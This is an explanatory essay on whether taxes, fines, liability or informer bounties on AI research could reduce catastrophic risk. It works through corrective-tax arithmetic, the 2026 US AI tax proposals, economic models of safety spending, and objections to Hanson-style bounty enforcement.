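# Taxing or penalising AI research: whether it could reduce risk, and where the argument fails

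## What it means to tax or penalise AI research

A tax or penalty on AI research is a charge that makes it less profitable to develop more capable AI models, so that companies do less of it. Its proponents worry about harms up to and including catastrophe, meaning an irreversible disaster such as the loss of human control over AI. No government is known to levy such a charge on the most advanced research, so anyone judging the idea has to rely on economic models, experience in other industries and argument.

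In an invented example, a company worth $50 billion plans a training run, the computation in which a model learns from data, using thousands of specialised chips over weeks or months. It expects to spend $1 billion on the run and earn $3 billion from the model. The model also has a 1% chance of causing a disaster that would destroy the company and cost the rest of the world trillions. The owners' average loss from the disaster is 1% of $50 billion, or $500 million, well below their expected $2 billion profit, so a board that considers only the company's finances approves the run. It ignores the trillions in other losses because they fall on people who own no shares and had no vote.

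Economists call this an externality, meaning a cost or benefit that falls on people other than those who decide on an activity. In *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, Faivre and Cen (2026) count catastrophic risk among the externalities of AI, along with more familiar ones such as job losses and higher water and electricity bills near data centres. Externalities can also be good. If an AI model helps chemists find a drug, patients who paid nothing for the training run gain from it, and part of the case against taxing research rests on such gains.

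A corrective tax, also called a Pigouvian tax, equals the harm that an activity does to others. A company that has to pay one bears the whole cost of its decision, and may still go ahead with a training run if the run is worth that much. "Penalty" is a broader term for any charge that makes an activity less profitable, whether a tax, a fine or an award of damages. A penalty need not equal the harm, and a government can set it far higher if it wants the work to stop.

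Every tax also needs a tax base, the thing that officials measure and charge for. The base for an AI tax could be chips, electricity, data, revenue or compute (the chips, data centres and electricity that companies use to train and run models). The choice matters because companies respond to what is taxed. For example, Faivre and Cen write that a tax on the electricity a data centre uses pushes its owner to use less, while a tax on the capacity it reserves pushes the owner towards steadier demand.

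Elasticity measures how much companies respond, as the percentage change in an activity when its cost rises by 1%. If a 10% rise in the cost of research leads companies to do 2% less of it, the elasticity is −0.2. At that elasticity, a government would need a very large tax to achieve a large reduction.

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models of their time, do both capability research, which makes models more capable, and safety research, which makes them less likely to cause harm. Both need compute, so a tax on compute that applies regardless of its use makes safety research more expensive too.

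### Raising money and reducing an activity

Most taxes exist to raise money or redistribute it from richer people to poorer ones, but some exist to change what people do. In Marquette Today's *Can tax policy help us control artificial intelligence* (2025), a lecturer gives the American petrol tax as an everyday example. The lecturer suggests that raising and redistributing money would take perhaps 150 pages of the federal tax code, and that the other 4,850 or so are there to encourage some behaviour and discourage other behaviour.

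A tax on AI can raise some money and slow AI somewhat, but it can't do a lot of both. Gordon and Patel, in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, point out that a tax which sharply reduces the use of AI shrinks its own base, while one that raises a lot of money probably does little to slow AI down. Suppose companies spend $100 billion a year on compute and a government adds a 10% tax. If spending falls by 1%, the tax brings in $9.9 billion and research goes on much as before. If spending falls by 60%, which someone who fears a catastrophe would prefer, the tax brings in $4 billion.

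A windfall profits tax takes only the profit beyond what a company needed to make its investment worthwhile. Gordon and Patel note that a tax on a true windfall leaves the investment intact. They count this in its favour because they are interested in the national debt, but it would make the tax useless for reducing research.

A tax on AI could also reduce risk indirectly, through the spending it funds. Faivre and Cen list three reasons to tax AI: to correct harmful activity, to redistribute its costs and gains, and to pay for oversight. Funding inspectors and auditors might lower the risk even if companies trained as many models as before. But this is an argument about spending, and the money could come from any tax.

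### What the 2026 proposals are for

American politicians and scholars produced a great many AI taxes in 2026, and few of them had anything to do with reducing research.

*34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026), published in October by the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a university policy centre, is the fullest catalogue of options. It sorts them by who would pay: ten taxes on data centres, two on chips, three on data, ten on AI companies and their products, four on automation, and five general reforms such as a wealth tax. Ramzanali's summary lists their purposes as raising revenue, making companies pay their fair share, making data centres bear the costs they impose on their neighbours, discouraging layoffs and speculative investment, and checking power. None of the 34 headings mentions training runs or research, although a tax on chips would make both more expensive as a side effect.

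Ramzanali starts by complaining that the tax code favours the AI industry. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI pay no federal corporate income tax because they make no profits, while five large technology companies that sell AI-related infrastructure and products received $75 billion in federal tax breaks in 2025. Anybody who wants to make research cost more would first have to offset these tax advantages.

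Senator Elizabeth Warren has proposed an excise tax (a tax on one particular good or activity) on the energy that data centres use. Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026) reports that she made the proposal in a *Time* op-ed in May, not in a bill. According to Fox Business' *Elizabeth Warren calls for taxing AI industry to 'invest in people'*, she argues that the tax would let households "recoup some of the gains of AI" without the United States losing its place in the race with other countries. A tax that leaves the country just as competitive would leave research roughly unchanged.

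Others did write bills, and Leddy's *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* describes two. Representative Andrea Salinas's bill would charge larger data centres one cent per kilowatt-hour. The money could go to uses including public lands, affordable housing and hazardous waste clean-up. Representative Greg Casar's bill would tax tokens, the small units of data by which AI companies measure use of their models, at a rate that depends on the unemployment rate. That tax rate would not change if AI became much more dangerous but nobody lost a job.

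Senator Bernie Sanders went furthest, with a bill that would impose a one-time 50% tax, paid in stock, on AI companies with at least $200 million in annual AI sales (AP, *Bernie Sanders unveils plan to give the public direct ownership of AI*, 2026). He estimated that the shares would create a public fund worth nearly $7 trillion, and that a 5% annual dividend would pay every American more than $1,000. He introduced the bill on 18 June, and it was referred to the Senate Finance Committee the same day. In August, BillTrack50 (2026) listed no further action.

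This is mostly redistribution, but it could also slow AI development. In a statement that appeared in Common Dreams' *Sanders Introduces Bill to 'Thwart Big Tech Oligarchs' Via 50% Public Stake*, Sanders said that Americans "must have the ability to slow it down". A seven-member commission would hold the public's shares and could use their votes to block company decisions. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month*, a hostile account of the bill, the government could also tax shares that a company issues later, to keep its stake at 50%. If an investor bought new shares to finance a training run, the government would receive a matching stake without paying for it. That ought to make money for research harder to raise, whether or not Sanders intends it.

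The only existing tax is Virginia's, which charges operators $0.011 for every kilowatt-hour their data centres consume from 1 July 2026 until the end of June 2028 (Virginia General Assembly, *Data center Electricity Consumption Tax*, 2026). The first collection was due in September (National Law Review, 2026). The proceeds go to the state's General Fund (WSLS, *Virginia lawmakers pass budget despite data center controversies*, 2026). Governor Abigail Spanberger said the tax's purpose was to ensure that the industry "pays its fair share" and does not drive up costs for families (Hampton Roads Messenger, *Governor Spanberger Statement on Passage of Virginia’s Budget*).

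The details fit that purpose and would make little sense for a tax meant to shrink anything. The state keeps at most $600 million a year and refunds the rest to the operators in proportion, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Virginia Lawmakers Strike Data Center Tax Deal After Budget Standoff* (2026). The Uptime Institute calculates that the industry would reach that ceiling at about 54.5 terawatt-hours a year. Beyond that, building more data centres does not increase the industry's total bill. Virginia also kept a sales-tax exemption for data-centre equipment that costs the state nearly $2 billion a year, about three times what the new tax can raise. A 100-megawatt site running at 90% capacity would owe about $8.7 million a year, which the Uptime Institute thinks is unlikely to outweigh the state's existing incentives.

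A few people do want a tax that slows AI or automation, but the harm that concerns them is lost work. The economist Simon Johnson has called a compute tax a sensible lever "to slow down automation", a remark that the Cato Institute (2026) quotes and disputes. In *AI Deceleration (or Acceleration) by Taxation*, Choi and Connell (2026) extend an economic model of automation to ask when taxes should slow AI and when they should speed it up. They conclude that any fixed policy is too fragile, because nobody yet knows whether AI will replace workers or complement them. The possibility that a tax would stifle innovation is usually treated as a difficulty, as it is in Irwin's (2026) *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*. The purpose of a tax on dangerous research would be to stifle some of that innovation.

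### Ways to make research cost more

A government that did want less capability research could tax the chips, electricity or computation it uses. Companies would pay the tax whether or not anything went wrong. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) mentions taxes on data centres' electricity and on the number of FLOPs each company uses. A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is a single step of arithmetic, and engineers count FLOPs to measure the size of a training run. Withdrawing a subsidy has the same effect as adding a tax. Senator Ron Wyden's draft proposal of August would do both, by introducing a tax on the gross receipts of data-centre operators and ending the rule that lets data-centre owners deduct the full cost of equipment at once.

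The law could instead forbid something, such as training a model above a certain size without a licence, and fine any company that did it anyway. The deterrent is roughly the size of the fine multiplied by the chance of getting caught. A fine of $400 million with a one-in-four chance of detection deters about as much as a certain charge of $100 million.

Under liability for harm, courts make a company pay for the damage its model does after it happens, so no official has to estimate the danger beforehand. But a company cannot pay more than it has. The company in the example above is worth $50 billion, which would cover only a small part of a loss in the trillions, and after the worst disasters there might be no court to sue in.

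Under a tradable permit system, the government decides how much of an activity to allow in a year, such as a total amount of training compute. It issues permits for that amount and lets companies trade them at a market price. A tax instead sets the price and lets companies choose the quantity. *AI Cap-and-Trade* applies permits to AI for the sake of efficiency, accessibility and sustainability, but the same system could ration dangerous training.

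### Four conditions

Whichever of these a government chose, it would lower the risk of catastrophe only if four things were true:

1. Research falls when it costs more.
2. Competition between developers does not undo the gain.
3. The charge tracks the danger.
4. The work does not move to places or firms that the rule does not reach.

If the charge does not reduce research, it only raises revenue. A company that expects $3 billion from a $1 billion training run will pay an extra $100 million and carry on.

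A developer that has to pay a tax or penalty on its research still has to compete with other developers, so it may save money by cutting testing and safety research, which its customers never see. The total amount of research can then fall while each new model becomes more likely to cause harm.

The charge has to rise with the danger of the work, because companies cut back on whatever costs them most, whether or not it is dangerous. Virginia's tax on a kilowatt-hour is the same whether the electricity stores holiday photographs or trains a frontier model. If a tax doesn't cover the dangerous part of the work, companies can reduce their tax by doing less of the harmless part, or even by switching to methods that are more dangerous but taxed less.

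Economists use the term "leakage" for the movement of work beyond a rule's reach. Senator Mike Rounds described this worry to Roll Call: "If you start to tax it, you slow it down, and it goes elsewhere". He grants that a tax would reduce American research but doubts that it would reduce the world's. Leakage would matter little for many local harms, because a data centre that leaves Virginia takes its noise and water use with it, but an AI catastrophe would affect Virginia wherever it began.

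Passing three of these tests is not enough. Suppose every country levies the same charge, so developers can't avoid it by moving research abroad. The charge applies only to capability research, and it rises with the hazardous abilities that outside testers find in a developer's models. Two rival developers each have $10 billion a year and have been spending $9 billion on capability research and $1 billion on safety research. Both face a charge of 10% of capability spending. Because neither dares to fall behind, each cuts capability research only slightly, to $8.8 billion, which leaves $320 million for safety research after the $880 million charge. Capability research has fallen by about 2%, the charge follows the hazardous abilities, and no research has moved abroad, but safety research has fallen by 68%. Unless the cut in capability research prevents more harm than the lost safety research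 would have, the charge has failed to lower the risk and may well have raised it.

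## The case for a tax equal to the expected harm

In that example the charge fell on capability spending, so developers could cover it by cutting safety research. Under a tax on expected harm, cutting safety research would increase what a developer owed. Expected harm is the size of a possible loss multiplied by its probability, and less safety research would raise that probability.

Faivre and Cen trace the corrective tax to the economist Arthur Pigou, who wrote about harms such as factory smoke in 1920. The law professors Eyal-Cohen and Arbel write in *Racing to Safety* (2026) that AI companies invest tens to hundreds of times more in making their models powerful than in making them safe. They blame this gap on the same kind of externality.

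### How the tax works

A company goes ahead with a training run when it expects to gain more than it spends. Call the gain G and the cost C, and let C include the company's own average losses if the run goes badly. The company goes ahead if

G > C

The run also imposes an expected harm on everyone else. This equals p × L, where p is the chance of disaster that the run adds and L is what the disaster would cost people outside the company. Once their losses count too, the run is worthwhile only if

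G > C + p × L

Some runs pass the first test and fail the second. They make money for the company and leave the world worse off. If the government charges a tax of exactly p × L, the company's own cost rises to C + p × L, and it goes ahead only with runs that pass the second test. Officials don't have to know what the company would earn or spend, because the company works that out for itself. They only have to estimate the harm. (If the run would also benefit outsiders, the right tax is lower, and opponents of taxing research think those benefits are large.)

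The $50 billion company from the earlier example expects to gain $1.5 billion from the run, after subtracting $500 million for its 1% chance of ruin. Suppose the disaster would cost everyone else $3 trillion. The tax would be 1% of that, or $30 billion, so the company would cancel the run.

Now suppose that $800 million of extra safety research would cut the chance of disaster from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000. Without the tax, the company would not pay for the research, because it would save the owners only $495 million in expected losses. With the tax, the research also cuts the company's tax bill from $30 billion to $300 million. The company does the research, goes ahead with the run and still expects to make $895 million. In general, a company facing this tax keeps adding safety measures until spending another dollar on them would save it less than a dollar in tax and expected losses combined.

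The company pays the tax before the training run, whether or not anything goes wrong, so collecting it does not depend on courts still functioning after a disaster. When the harm is hard to reverse, Faivre and Cen think it important to charge for development itself, and not only for later use of the model. They expect some companies to pass a tax on to customers through higher prices, but they don't regard this as a failure, because higher prices reduce AI use.

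### Rewards as well as penalties

Eyal-Cohen and Arbel would use the tax code to reward safety as well as punish the lack of it. Their 2025 draft proposed four measures, according to TaxProf Blog's *Eyal & Arbel*: tax credits for safety research, credits for customers who buy safe AI products, escalating penalties for companies that do not comply, and public safety research funded by the penalties.

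Doron Narotzki, a tax scholar who reviewed the draft, explains that the research credit is modelled on the Orphan Drug Tax Credit, which rewards American companies for developing drugs for diseases too rare to be profitable. AI companies could claim the research credit for work such as testing whether a model withstands attack. The penalties would include a surcharge for preventable risks, such as deploying a system that foreseeably harms critical infrastructure. A company whose AI caused a serious safety failure would also have to return tax benefits it had received.

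These penalties, which the draft describes as corrective taxes, only partly resemble the tax derived above. A surcharge for failing to meet a safety standard works more like a fine, because a company that meets the standard pays nothing for the remaining risk, however large.

A different weakness of the credit is that it does not make a dangerous run less profitable. If a developer already spends $1 billion a year on safety research, a 20% credit gives it $200 million for work it would have done anyway, which it can spend on capability research. Companies could also relabel ordinary work as safety research to claim the credit. The draft, *Tax Levers for a Safer AI Future* (2025), answers that the Internal Revenue Service already has experience judging claims for research credits and could demand detailed records.

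The published version moves further from penalties, keeping only a provision for the government to take back tax benefits from unsafe developers. Eyal-Cohen and Arbel now count it as an advantage that tax incentives can reward safety "without making capability research unprofitable". Their reason is largely political. The White House treats AI as a race that America must win, and rules that bind only American companies look like a handicap. Arbel's "catalytic regulation", set out in AI Frontiers' *Catalytic Regulation*, also relies on rewards, such as safety credits and government contracts. These incentives may well produce more safety research, but reducing capability research requires a tax that makes it more expensive.

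### What the tax would be

To calculate such a tax, officials need to put a dollar value on the loss. US agencies routinely value a life at about $10 million when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. The figure comes from what people will give up to avoid small risks. If the average person would pay $100 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying, 100,000 such people would together pay $10 million to prevent one expected death.

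The United States has about 340 million people. At $10 million per life, the loss of all of them comes to $3.4 quadrillion. The tax on a training run that adds a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing everyone is therefore $34 billion, which is the same $100 for each American.

A company that expected to gain $10 billion from that run would cancel it at any probability above about 3 in a million, the point at which the tax reaches $10 billion. The tax here counts only American lives. If officials valued all of the world's roughly 8 billion people at the same rate, the threshold would fall to about 1 in 8 million.

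| Chance of killing everyone that the run adds | Tax, counting American lives only | Tax as a share of a $10 billion gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 billion | $3.4 million | 0.03% |
| 1 in 10 million | $340 million | 3.4% |
| 1 in 1 million | $3.4 billion | 34% |
| 1 in 100,000 | $34 billion | 340% |
| 1 in 1,000 | $3.4 trillion | 34,000% |

The tax is a minor expense if a training run has a 1 in 10 million chance of causing the harm, but it works as a ban if the chance is 3 in a million. Those probabilities differ by a factor of about 30, and nobody can measure the danger of a training run anywhere near that precisely.

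Surveys don't settle how large the tax should be. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate of the existential risk from AI as a whole was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. If the risk were 5% and came equally from 100 training runs, each run would add a risk of 1 in 2,000 and owe $1.7 trillion, which no company could pay. Someone who thought the total risk was one in a million would charge each run $34 million, which would add 3.4% to the cost of a $1 billion run.

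An early forum estimate was based on the cost of cancelling out the danger, not on the value of life. It used a 2017 guess that $10 million of extra funding could remove 1% of the risk from AI, which implies that about $1 billion could remove all of it. Dividing this among the world's supposed 20,000 AI researchers gave a charge of about $45,000 per researcher per year. An employer could instead do about as much good by hiring one safety researcher for every two capability researchers.

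That sum is much easier to pay, but it is the cost of offsetting the harm, not the size of the harm. It also rests on the doubtful assumption that removing the last 1% of the risk costs the same as removing the first 1%. At $45,000 each, 20,000 researchers would pay $900 million a year. With American lives valued at $10 million each, that would be the correct tax only if all AI research worldwide added about a 1 in 4 million chance of catastrophe each year.

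### How much it is worth spending to reduce the risk

Jones, an economist at Stanford, asks how much of its income a country should spend on making AI less dangerous, and does not calculate a tax. He concludes that the country should spend a great deal under most of the assumptions he tries.

He begins with Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3%. In response, the United States gave up roughly 4% of GDP through reduced economic activity. If AI carries a 1% risk of killing everyone, the usual value of life implies that each American should be willing to pay $100,000 to remove that risk, more than annual GDP per person ($85,000).

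That is what complete safety would be worth, but spending might not reduce the risk much. Jones's formula therefore multiplies how effective the spending is by how large the risk is and by how much people value the rest of their lives. For a cautious estimate, he supposes that 1% more spending reduces the risk by 0.01%, an elasticity of −0.01. He assumes a 1% risk and values an average American's remaining life at 180 times a year's consumption. The result is 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%, so the country should spend nearly 2% of GDP on reducing the risk.

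His full model gives a much larger answer, mainly because spending reduces risk more effectively in it. It assumes that the danger arrives once, after ten years, and that half of the 1% risk is removable. Spending a year's GDP would eliminate half of that removable part. People in the model care only about themselves, not future generations. Under these assumptions, the best level of spending is 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which reduces the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

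The answer changes a lot with the assumptions. It falls to 8.3% of GDP if the initial risk is half as large, and to 5.9% if only a fifth of the risk is removable. It rises to 29.5% if people also care about one future generation the size of the present one. Jones ran 10 million simulations with different values, drawing the initial risk from between 0% and 2%. The average answer was 8.1% of GDP. In 65.1% of the simulations it was worth spending at least 1%, and in 33.1% it was best to spend nothing. The 33.1% is not the probability that spending is pointless, because these percentages depend on the ranges Jones chose and nobody has data on how much safety a trillion dollars would buy.

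Deciding how much to spend on AI safety is different from setting a tax. If Jones lowers the initial risk to 0.1% and keeps his other main assumptions, spending reduces the risk too little to be worthwhile, so the best budget is zero. But a company whose training run *added* a 0.1% risk of killing everyone would still owe $3.4 trillion. The tax can make sense even if nobody knows how to make AI safer, because the company can avoid the harm by not doing the run.

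Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach a similar conclusion with a model that covers a much longer period. Even when they cap the risk of extinction at a level that seems almost negligible, a government acting for everyone's benefit would give up a substantial share of consumption to avoid that risk. It would give up the most when it is patient and expects AI to produce fast growth, because extinction would then destroy a more valuable future.

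These models support the claim that the harm could be enormous, but a tax office couldn't use them to set the charge for a particular training run. Jones assumes that companies will develop AI, and leaves for other work the question of whether the growth justifies the risk. He does think the companies' decisions have huge externalities, and he ends his paper by asking whether governments should tax GPUs, the chips used to train AI models, and spend the money on safety research.

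### Is the first developer the dangerous one?

A tonne of carbon dioxide does about the same damage whoever emits it, so a thousand motorists do about a thousand times as much harm as one, and a single tax rate suits everybody. AI research may be different. Sammet and Wale proposed a tax on large training runs based on model size and the amount of data. A reader objected that the comparison with carbon fails because the first company to reach a new level of AI capability creates a large risk, and companies that later train similar or weaker models add less. Once a much stronger model exists, a $1 billion charge for training something like the original ChatGPT would make no difference to the risk of catastrophe.

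The reader suggested a tax based on how a new model compares with the best existing one. For example, a company might pay only if its model had at least 30% as many parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns) as the leading model, and pay more the further it went above that line.

This is a good objection to a flat rate, but a tax on expected harm can accommodate it. The tax should equal the harm that a run *adds*, so the leader should pay more than the followers. Suppose the first company to reach some capability owes $34 billion, the second owes $1 billion, and each expects to gain $10 billion. Both would rather be second, so neither starts, which people who fear a catastrophe would welcome.

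The tax is harder to set when two developers are level. Suppose each is about to reach the same capability, whose existence would create a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing everyone. If either stopped, the other would still get there, so each can truthfully claim that its own run adds almost no risk. A tax office that assessed them separately would collect almost nothing, even though together they had created an expected harm of $34 billion. A government with power over both should compare a world with both runs to a world with neither, and divide the $34 billion between them. At $17 billion each, both would stop. If one of them is in a country that doesn't charge the tax, stopping the other may achieve very little.

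Some of the danger also grows with the number of developers, much as the harm from carbon grows with the number of emitters. If terrorists could use a model to design a biological weapon, every company that offers such a model gives them another chance. A follower with poor safeguards might even add more danger than the leader did. A tax on the leader alone would not cover the danger that followers add.

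The same reader doubted that a tax was the right tool. Carbon taxes are attractive because billions of people decide what to burn, and no official could approve each decision. The reader guessed that fewer than five companies had a realistic chance of being first to develop AI with general human-level abilities, and that no more than 20 could meaningfully advance the field. With so few companies, an international body could decide whether to permit each large training run, which is an argument for fixed limits rather than a tax.

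### Setting a rate when experts disagree

Nobody knows what probability to put into the formula, and the best-known researchers disagree widely. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, contrast Geoffrey Hinton, who resigned from Google to speak openly about the threat from AI, with Yann LeCun and Richard Sutton, who consider such fears overblown. All three have won the Turing Award, one of the highest honours in computing.

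Disagreement about the expected harm makes it hard to choose a tax rate, and it can also change how companies respond to the tax. In a model by Guerreiro and colleagues, a developer decides whether to release an AI product to everyone or test it on a limited group first. The developer is more optimistic than the public and expects testing to lower the public's estimate of the danger. If its tax depends on future harm or future test results, it therefore expects to pay less than officials think it will. Officials could raise the rate to compensate, but they can't see how optimistic the developer is. Guerreiro and colleagues conclude that taxes on expected or actual harm fail to produce the best amount of testing and release. They would have the regulator require a test where necessary and then decide whether to allow a full release.

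The problem is smaller for a fixed bill that a company must pay before a training run, because a bill of $34 billion costs an optimist and a pessimist the same amount. The proposed alternative also depends on a test being safe to run, which it may not be if the test itself could cause an irreversible disaster. In an earlier version of the paper, Guerreiro and colleagues worked out corrective taxes that would produce the efficient result, but thought limited liability and differing beliefs would make them hard to apply. They also cite work by Joshua Gans in which a tax set in advance succeeds, though his model does not include developers' hidden beliefs about the danger.

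Defenders of a tax reply that charging nothing also sets a tax rate. A government that does so is acting as if the expected harm were zero, and almost nobody in the debate is confident that it is. Narotzki reports that Eyal-Cohen and Arbel answer the complaint about poor safety metrics by arguing that waiting for perfect measurements favours capability research, which continues in the meantime. Faivre and Cen say that governments can deliberately underestimate the harm to limit the distortion and still collect revenue.

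Biologists had a similar argument over experiments that made H5N1 bird flu transmissible through the air between mammals. Farquhar, Cotton-Barratt and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Pricing Externalities to Balance Public Risks and Benefits of Research*, proposed adding the expected cost of an accident to the price of each research grant, so that funders would weigh the work's scientific value against its full cost to society. Farquhar and colleagues accept that any risk estimate would be highly uncertain, but think an explicit number is better than an implicit one because people can see it and argue about it.

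Farquhar and colleagues had more evidence to work from than an AI tax office would. An accidental pandemic requires a series of events, such as a laboratory leak followed by spread through the population, and analysts can estimate the chance of each from records of past accidents and models of disease. There is no record of past AI catastrophes from which to make similar estimates. Farquhar and colleagues also warn against penalising laboratories for reporting accidents and near misses. Similarly, an AI developer whose tax rose whenever it found a dangerous ability would have a reason to stop looking for them.

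A positive tax is better than none as long as it does not exceed the expected harm. Suppose the true expected harm of a run is $34 billion and the government charges $5 billion. The tax stops only runs worth less than $5 billion to the company, all of which would have done more expected harm than good. But if the true expected harm is $1 billion, the same tax also stops runs worth between $1 billion and $5 billion, which should have gone ahead. An official who wants to be sure of doing no damage therefore has to set a very low rate, which achieves very little. At an assumed risk of one in a billion, the tax is $3.4 million, which is safely harmless but would not deter a company that expects to make $10 billion from a run.

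Officials could instead average the experts' estimates. Suppose they give a 90% weight to experts who think a run adds no risk and a 10% weight to experts who think it adds 1 in 10,000. The average is 1 in 100,000, the tax is $34 billion and the run does not happen. If they cut the weight on the worried experts to 1%, the tax falls to $3.4 billion and the run goes ahead. The result depends almost entirely on how much weight officials give the most worried experts, and they can't use economics to choose that weight.

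Faivre and Cen call the probability and expected harm of catastrophe "inherently speculative" and do not try to calculate a tax rate for it. They suggest that taxes on excess or windfall profits may suit the risks of very large models, but acknowledge that such taxes do not put a price on the harm itself. Under a true windfall tax, the company whose run has a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing everyone would still go ahead, and would pay part of its profit in tax.

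## The case for fines, bounties and liability

A tax on expected harm requires officials to estimate how dangerous each training run is. A government that bans some research and fines offenders can skip most of that work. It decides once what to forbid, and then needs a fine large enough that anyone considering breaking the rule would expect to lose more than they gain.

The standard economic account of such bets comes from Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*. In his model, people break the law when they expect to do better that way than by spending the same time and money on something else. Let p be the chance of conviction, F the fine, and G the gain over the best legal alternative. Someone who cares only about the average outcome obeys the law if

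p × F > G

The company in the earlier example expected to make $2 billion from its training run. If the law forbade the run and the authorities had a 10% chance of proving the offence, the fine would have to exceed $20 billion to deter the company. With a 1% chance, it would have to exceed $200 billion, but the company is worth only $50 billion and can't lose more than that. No fine will deter it unless the chance of conviction is above 4%.

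Becker noticed that governments can save money by raising fines and catching fewer offenders, because police and courts cost a lot while a fine only moves money from one person to another. If offenders respond only to p × F, the cheapest policy is to catch very few of them and impose enormous fines. But Becker also cites studies of seven American felonies in which offenders usually responded more to the chance of conviction than to the severity of the punishment. Along with the limit on what a company can pay, this suggests that a ban on AI research would need a high chance of detection. Supporters of bounties think that paying the people who know most about the offence can provide it.

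### Hanson's fine-insured bounty

The economist Robin Hanson designed a general system of criminal law around such payments. As Hanson, in *Privately Enforced & Punished Crime*, describes it, the system works in four steps:

1. Everyone buys insurance that covers fines for any crime they might commit, up to at least a few million dollars.
2. Private bounty hunters collect evidence of crimes at their own expense and take the cases to court.
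3. If the court convicts, the offender or the insurer pays a fine.
4. The hunter who proved the case receives a bounty, which the fine helps to fund.

Insurers don't want to pay fines, so they have a reason to prevent crimes. In *Who Vouches For You?*, Hanson suggests that people might lower their premiums by accepting curfews, letting the insurer read their emails, or agreeing to share punishment with their friends. Almost all punishments would be fines, though a contract with an insurer could add prison or exile. Failing to buy insurance is the only offence that might need another official punishment.

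A higher fine makes insurers and their clients work harder to prevent crimes, while a higher bounty makes hunters work harder to prove them. In *Bounty Hunter Blackmail*, Hanson proposes a fine equal to the harm a crime does divided by the chance of catching the criminal, plus the cost of enforcement. Leaving that cost aside, offenders would on average pay exactly for the harm they did, as under a corrective tax.

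Hanson wants competition among bounty hunters to stop police officers from protecting one another, and he does not propose changing which acts are crimes. His system might therefore help a government enforce a ban on AI research, but it is not a reason to introduce one.

### Paying informers to stop AI research

An early forum proposal applied the idea to AI with a deliberately small example. Arkansas would impose a $1,000 fine on anyone who tried to advance AI and pay the money to whoever reported them. An informer could report a whole team at once and collect $1,000 for each member, so the reward would grow with the size of the project. If the fine were $1 million, an employee who proved a case against 999 colleagues would receive $999 million.

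The proposer argued that AI research is unusually easy to detect, because few people can do it alone and colleagues usually know or suspect what a project is for. Insurers could charge more to people who buy a lot of graphics chips, as they do to drivers who run red lights. The proposer also expected bounties to be popular, because most voters earn much less than AI researchers and might enjoy collecting money from them.

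Extinction Bounties, a website that advocates this approach, presents it as a proposal for legislation. It says any bounty would need democratic deliberation, legal authority and safeguards, and that it is not inviting private policing. The site's *The Goal* compares AI companies to organised crime, where members keep one another's secrets and ordinary policing works poorly, and argues that a large reward would give each member a reason to talk. Extinction Bounties also cites two American precedents, the Securities and Exchange Commission's whistleblower programme and the False Claims Act, which lets private citizens sue on the government's behalf when it has been defrauded and keep part of the money recovered.

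These precedents make it plausible that insiders will report their employers for money. But fraud is a familiar offence with an identifiable loss, and it can often be proved from invoices and accounts, so the precedents don't show that a bounty would work for an offence as new as dangerous research.

The size of the fine is also a problem. Extinction Bounties' *How large should an extinction bounty be?* starts with Hanson's formula. At $10 million per life for everyone in the world, the formula gives a fine of $82 billion for a one-in-a-million chance of extinction, even before dividing by the chance of detection. Extinction Bounties accepts that nobody could pay such fines and suggests that $1 million might be enough, because talented people have plenty of other careers open to them.

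A fine of $1 million can be justified only as a deterrent, because it doesn't measure the harm. Fining each researcher once looks too weak, since a company that expects to make $2 billion could pay the fines. Extinction Bounties would let bounty hunters claim again if the work continued, perhaps for every person and every day. A team of 1,000 would then owe $1 billion a day, and a company worth $50 billion would run out of money in 50 days. This would stop a project conducted openly if courts could convict 1,000 people a day, but a court order to close the laboratory would do the same with much less work.

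Extinction Bounties' *What if someone cannot pay an extinction bounty they are guilty for?* proposes jail for offenders who run out of money. The site leaves open whether insurance should be compulsory, though most of its case for private monitoring depends on insurers. Insurers might usefully supervise companies whose work comes close to the legal limit, but they would do little for a company that clearly intends to cross it. An insurer that understood the plan would charge at least the fines it expected to pay, or refuse to sell the policy.

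There is also a loophole if an informer receives the whole fine, because offenders can report themselves and get their money back. Extinction Bounties' *What About Turning Yourself In?* concedes that this could make sense once. Hanson proposes paying no bounty to people who confess, and charging them a lower fine if they do so quickly. This closes the loophole as long as they can't have someone else collect the bounty for them.

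### Objections to bounties

A fine needs a clear offence, but Extinction Bounties says the details "can, and probably should, be left a little fuzzy". Under its proposal, existing models and products built on them would be legal, but training a more powerful model would probably not be. A critic of the forum proposal, who knew some theorems, wrote some code and sometimes discussed AI papers, asked how anyone could tell that these activities were not AI research. The proposer suggested using a coarse test, such as whether somebody is paid to work on anything related to AI, and accepting some mistakes.

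The coarse test is easier to apply, but it would cover a programmer who maintains a hospital's scan-reading software and almost every professional safety researcher. A better rule would require a licence to train a model with more than a stated amount of compute. Companies would know in advance whether they were breaking the law, and their chip purchases and electricity bills would provide evidence. Bounties would then help enforce this limit, and their usefulness would depend on how good the limit was.

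Innocent people might also struggle to defend themselves. The critic compared the scheme to McCarthyism, the American campaign against suspected communists in the 1950s, and asked how the accused could prove their innocence without letting investigators search their homes and computers. The proposer replied that communism's failure to take over the United States was weak evidence that such policies work, and that people could find other jobs within a few months. But the campaign may not have been what kept communism out, and the reply about jobs implies that people who had done nothing dangerous would lose theirs.

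Extinction Bounties' *The Catches* gives the better reply that a hunter earns nothing unless the court convicts. Under Hanson's system, the accused would also have an insurer with the money to fight a weak case, and hunters would have to pay for any harm they caused. Older proposals for private enforcement would make losing accusers pay the defendant's legal costs.

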